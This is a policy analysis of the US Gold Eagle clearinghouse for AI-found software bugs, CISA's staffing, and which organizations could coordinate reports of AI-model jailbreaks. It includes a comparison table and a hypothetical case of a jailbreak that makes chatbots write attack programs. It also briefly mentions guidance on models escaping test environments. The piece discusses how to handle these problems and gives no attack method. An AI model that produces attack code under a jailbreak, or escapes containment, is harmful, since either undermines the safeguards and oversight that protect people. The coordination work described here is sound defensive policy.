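President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and CISA. When the White House (2026) announced the launch on July 14, Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities. Companies take part voluntarily.

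Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not initially said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

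AI models now find software bugs much faster than people can fix them. In *Gold Eagle*, published by her disclosure consultancy Luta Security, Moussouris reports that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs Anthropic had reported to software makers had patches. The Gold Eagle initiative is supposed to stop participants from searching the same programs twice, confirm that reported bugs are real, remove duplicates and get the most dangerous bugs fixed first. It focuses on open-source software, whose volunteer developers say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them.

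Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, CERT/CC's case communication system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Automated tools analyze and rank the reports, then pass them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. The administration has not named the companies involved, though Anthropic has said it will take part.

#### Whether it takes reports about models

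Gold Eagle's stated task does not include weaknesses in AI models. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the clearinghouse look for "software vulnerabilities" and help distribute patches for them. CISA describes what it receives as "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which seems to mean reports that people produced with AI's help. The public descriptions do not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Nothing published since the launch supports the idea that the clearinghouse would sort jailbreak reports too, though that seemed likely in June.

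Gold Eagle would be a good fit for a coding error in SGLang but not for a jailbreak of Claude. Someone who found such a jailbreak could still report it to CERT/CC through VINCE, as FLARE-AI does, and CERT/CC might then take the case under its ordinary process.

That route has become more confusing. CISA scheduled its own system, VINCE-NT, to launch on September 17. After November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to submit it there, while CERT/CC continues to accept reports through the older system. A finder who sends a jailbreak to CERT/CC can no longer assume that CISA will act on it.

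#### What critics say

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, thinks the private sector was already handling bugs found by AI. Three industry projects to do this had appeared shortly before Gold Eagle: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Athena from the security company Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Stamos would rather restaff CISA, which Congress had already put in charge of warning people about vulnerabilities.

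Moussouris is less dismissive and thinks a clearinghouse that checks reports and sends fixes to everyone affected could be valuable, but she doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts for a program this large. Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months without more money. Moussouris also objects that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships for coordinating disclosure. That objection may be slightly unfair, because a Treasury office already shares threat information with banks, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains. But that office deals with companies that use software, and Gold Eagle also has to persuade the people who write it.

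Moussouris adds that a central store of unfixed bugs would attract attackers, since one break-in could reveal flaws in hundreds of products. A jailbreak clearinghouse would have the same problem. It could keep its prompts offline and delete them after the last retest, but then it couldn't rerun them against later models. A better compromise would be to keep a small encrypted test set and delete the rest.

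Companies also don't know how long they must keep Gold Eagle's findings secret. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mayer Brown, raises the question of whether a software company that finds a bug through the program may tell its own customers. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said that getting industry to participate could be one of the biggest challenges. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the program would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 information-sharing law.

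Gold Eagle's most immediate effect on jailbreak reports may be to crowd the queue at CERT/CC. If thousands of AI-generated bug reports arrive through the same system, a report of a dangerous jailbreak could sit unread among them. A separate queue for model weaknesses, with its own analysts, would cost little compared with the rest of the program.

### What the American bodies can still do

CISA had lost about a third of its workforce by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's budget proposed further cuts of up to $707 million and 766 jobs. CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, and it did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies first did. The Brennan Center adds that the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. One industry source told Axios that companies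 found it harder to know whom at CISA to give threat intelligence to, which is a serious problem because the agency depends on people contacting it.

CISA has since tried to rebuild. Andersen, now its acting director, planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that Andersen told reporters in September he needed staff who could "pivot from day to day". Hiring generalists makes sense for a short-staffed agency, but they will need help to judge whether a model's answer about malware is any good.

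CISA still does some work on AI. In October, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that CISA and the National Security Agency had led work on new guidance for developers on securing the isolated environments where they test models. The guidance is voluntary and concerns models that escape these environments, so it doesn't create a process for jailbreak reports.

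CISA also had no visible part in the White House's main AI security project, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Trump announced this task force on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of it, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The task force's November 12 talks on reporting were also about attackers who use AI, according to EconoTimes.

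MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, lost its federal subsidy and most of its members. Its parent organization, the Center for Internet Security, began a pilot with OpenAI in September, according to Fox-Sowell's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that participants will use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five full-time security staff, so the help is probably welcome. But if somebody finds a weakness in an OpenAI model, MS-ISAC may have to warn its members about a partner's product.

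Government funding for the CVE catalog nearly ran out in April 2025. The money arrived in time, but Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* reports that members of the CVE board announced a separate foundation because they worried about depending on one funder.

NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and analysis to CVE entries. According to a social media post on home.social's *#cisa* page, NIST no longer does this for every entry and now concentrates on a much narrower set. In August NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the database. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes meant to rebuild the wider CVE system. People struggling to keep up with ordinary bugs are unlikely to take on jailbreaks soon, particularly while specialists still dispute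 whether jailbreaks belong in the CVE catalog.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. The new sector would include data centers, chips, leading AI models, their weights, and the systems developers use to evaluate and align them. CISA already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

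Designation would make AI companies eligible for government help, often free, such as incident response and threat intelligence. It would also give them an obvious agency to call, which would have helped Anthropic in June. Jessica Maksimov, who cowrote the proposal, favors CISA because AI will spread through every sector and CISA has experience with problems that cross sectors.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who would lead, since the Treasury and Commerce departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. He adds that CISA can already call quick meetings and add companies to existing sectors through ANCHOR-CI. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, warns that the 16 existing sectors vary widely in how well they work.

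The proposal is mainly about protecting AI companies from attack. A jailbreak usually endangers other people, not the company, so designation alone would not oblige anyone to coordinate jailbreak reports. Designation could still help indirectly if it gave CISA money to hire people who understand models.

### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are judgments about how each candidate would handle a serious jailbreak that an outsider reports, based on conditions in December 2026.

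| | Existing ISACs and CERT/CC | Government-led AI-ISAC | Independent clearinghouse | Developers' body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Weak: CERT/CC often sees only a model's inputs and outputs | Fair: CAISI already tests developers' models and safeguards | Fair: developers could grant access by contract | Strong: members own the models, though not those of outsiders |
| Expertise | Fair: good at disclosure and hacking, short of AI, biology and chemistry specialists | Fair: CAISI has testers, but CISA has lost many staff | Fair: it could hire specialists, but has none yet | Strong: members employ the people who build the safeguards |
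| Finders' trust | Strong: CERT/CC has worked with them for decades and accepts pseudonyms | Weak: it would mainly serve companies, and some finders avoid governments | Fair: it offers credit and payment, but checks identities | Weak: companies could play down a finding or demand silence |
| Developers' trust | Fair: some changed their services after CERT/CC's notices in 2025 | Weak: they remember the recall of Fable 5 | Fair: they would help write the standards but not set the grades | Strong: an agreement limits what recipients can do with a report |
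| Independence | Fair: no developer controls CERT/CC, but it relies on US government money | Fair: free of the developers, but open to political pressure | Fair: no single company controls it, but all of them pay | Weak: members judge their own failures |
| Legal cover | Fair: the 2015 Act probably covers hacking jailbreaks, but not biological ones | Fair: the same Act applies, and a charter could add confidentiality rules | Weak: it would need new contracts and promises not to sue finders | Fair: members have a contract, but antitrust suits remain a risk |
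| Funding | Weak: CERT/CC lacks analysts and many ISACs live on fees | Weak: it has no known budget | Fair: developers could easily afford it, but have made no public commitment | Strong: large companies can pay for it themselves |
| Speed | Fair: CERT/CC took five weeks to notify seven companies | Weak: it has not opened | Weak: someone has to build it first | Strong: prompts could reach other members' engineers within a day |

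A developers' body gets the most "strong" ratings, but adding them up would be misleading because the body is weak on independence and finders' trust, and money can't easily fix either. If finders don't trust it with their jailbreaks, it will have few to share, however quickly it can share them.

CERT/CC is weak on model access and funding. Both are easier to supply than decades of good relations with finders, since a developer can grant access by signing a contract, and Congress or the developers could pay for more analysts. The clearinghouse has few outright weaknesses on paper, but it has never handled a case, which makes it the easiest candidate to rate generously.

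### Dividing the work

The candidates could divide the work. CERT/CC could give each case a number, notify the developers, keep the deadline and publish the result. CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could test and grade jailbreaks that involve weapons, so that CERT/CC would not have to store the models' answers. Once CERT/CC had confirmed a jailbreak, the Forum could pass prompts and fixes among its members. Sector ISACs would hear about a jailbreak only when their members could do something about it. If the AI-ISAC ever opens, it could concentrate on attacks that use AI and connect the developers with the sector ISACs.

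Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak that makes two companies' chatbots write attack programs. While testing it, CERT/CC discovers that one of the programs exploits an unknown fault in hospital scheduling software. CERT/CC keeps handling the jailbreak and passes the software fault to Gold Eagle, which looks for the software's maintainers. When they release a patch, Health-ISAC tells hospitals to install it. Health-ISAC can send that alert weeks before the companies fix the jailbreak, as long as it doesn't reveal how the fault was found.

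A report can get lost each time one organization transfers it to another. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, expects that every software vulnerability will need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". CERT/CC should remain responsible for a jailbreak case until the next organization confirms in writing that it has taken over its part. The developers should also all know which organization's deadline applies, or each will follow the latest deadline.

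CERT/CC could not do this with its present staff. The developers could pay into a fund for a jailbreak team, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to fund bounties. CERT/CC would choose whom to hire and which cases to take. Government money should cover part of the cost so that no company can close the team by withdrawing. Allied governments could contribute too, since the CVE scare showed the risk of depending on one US agency.

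Moussouris advises Gold Eagle to record how long fixes take now, so people can later tell whether it helped. CERT/CC could do the same for jailbreaks, starting with how many days it takes to confirm a report, notify every affected developer and complete a successful retest. If, after a year of proper funding, reports were still waiting for weeks, that would be a good reason to build the independent clearinghouse.
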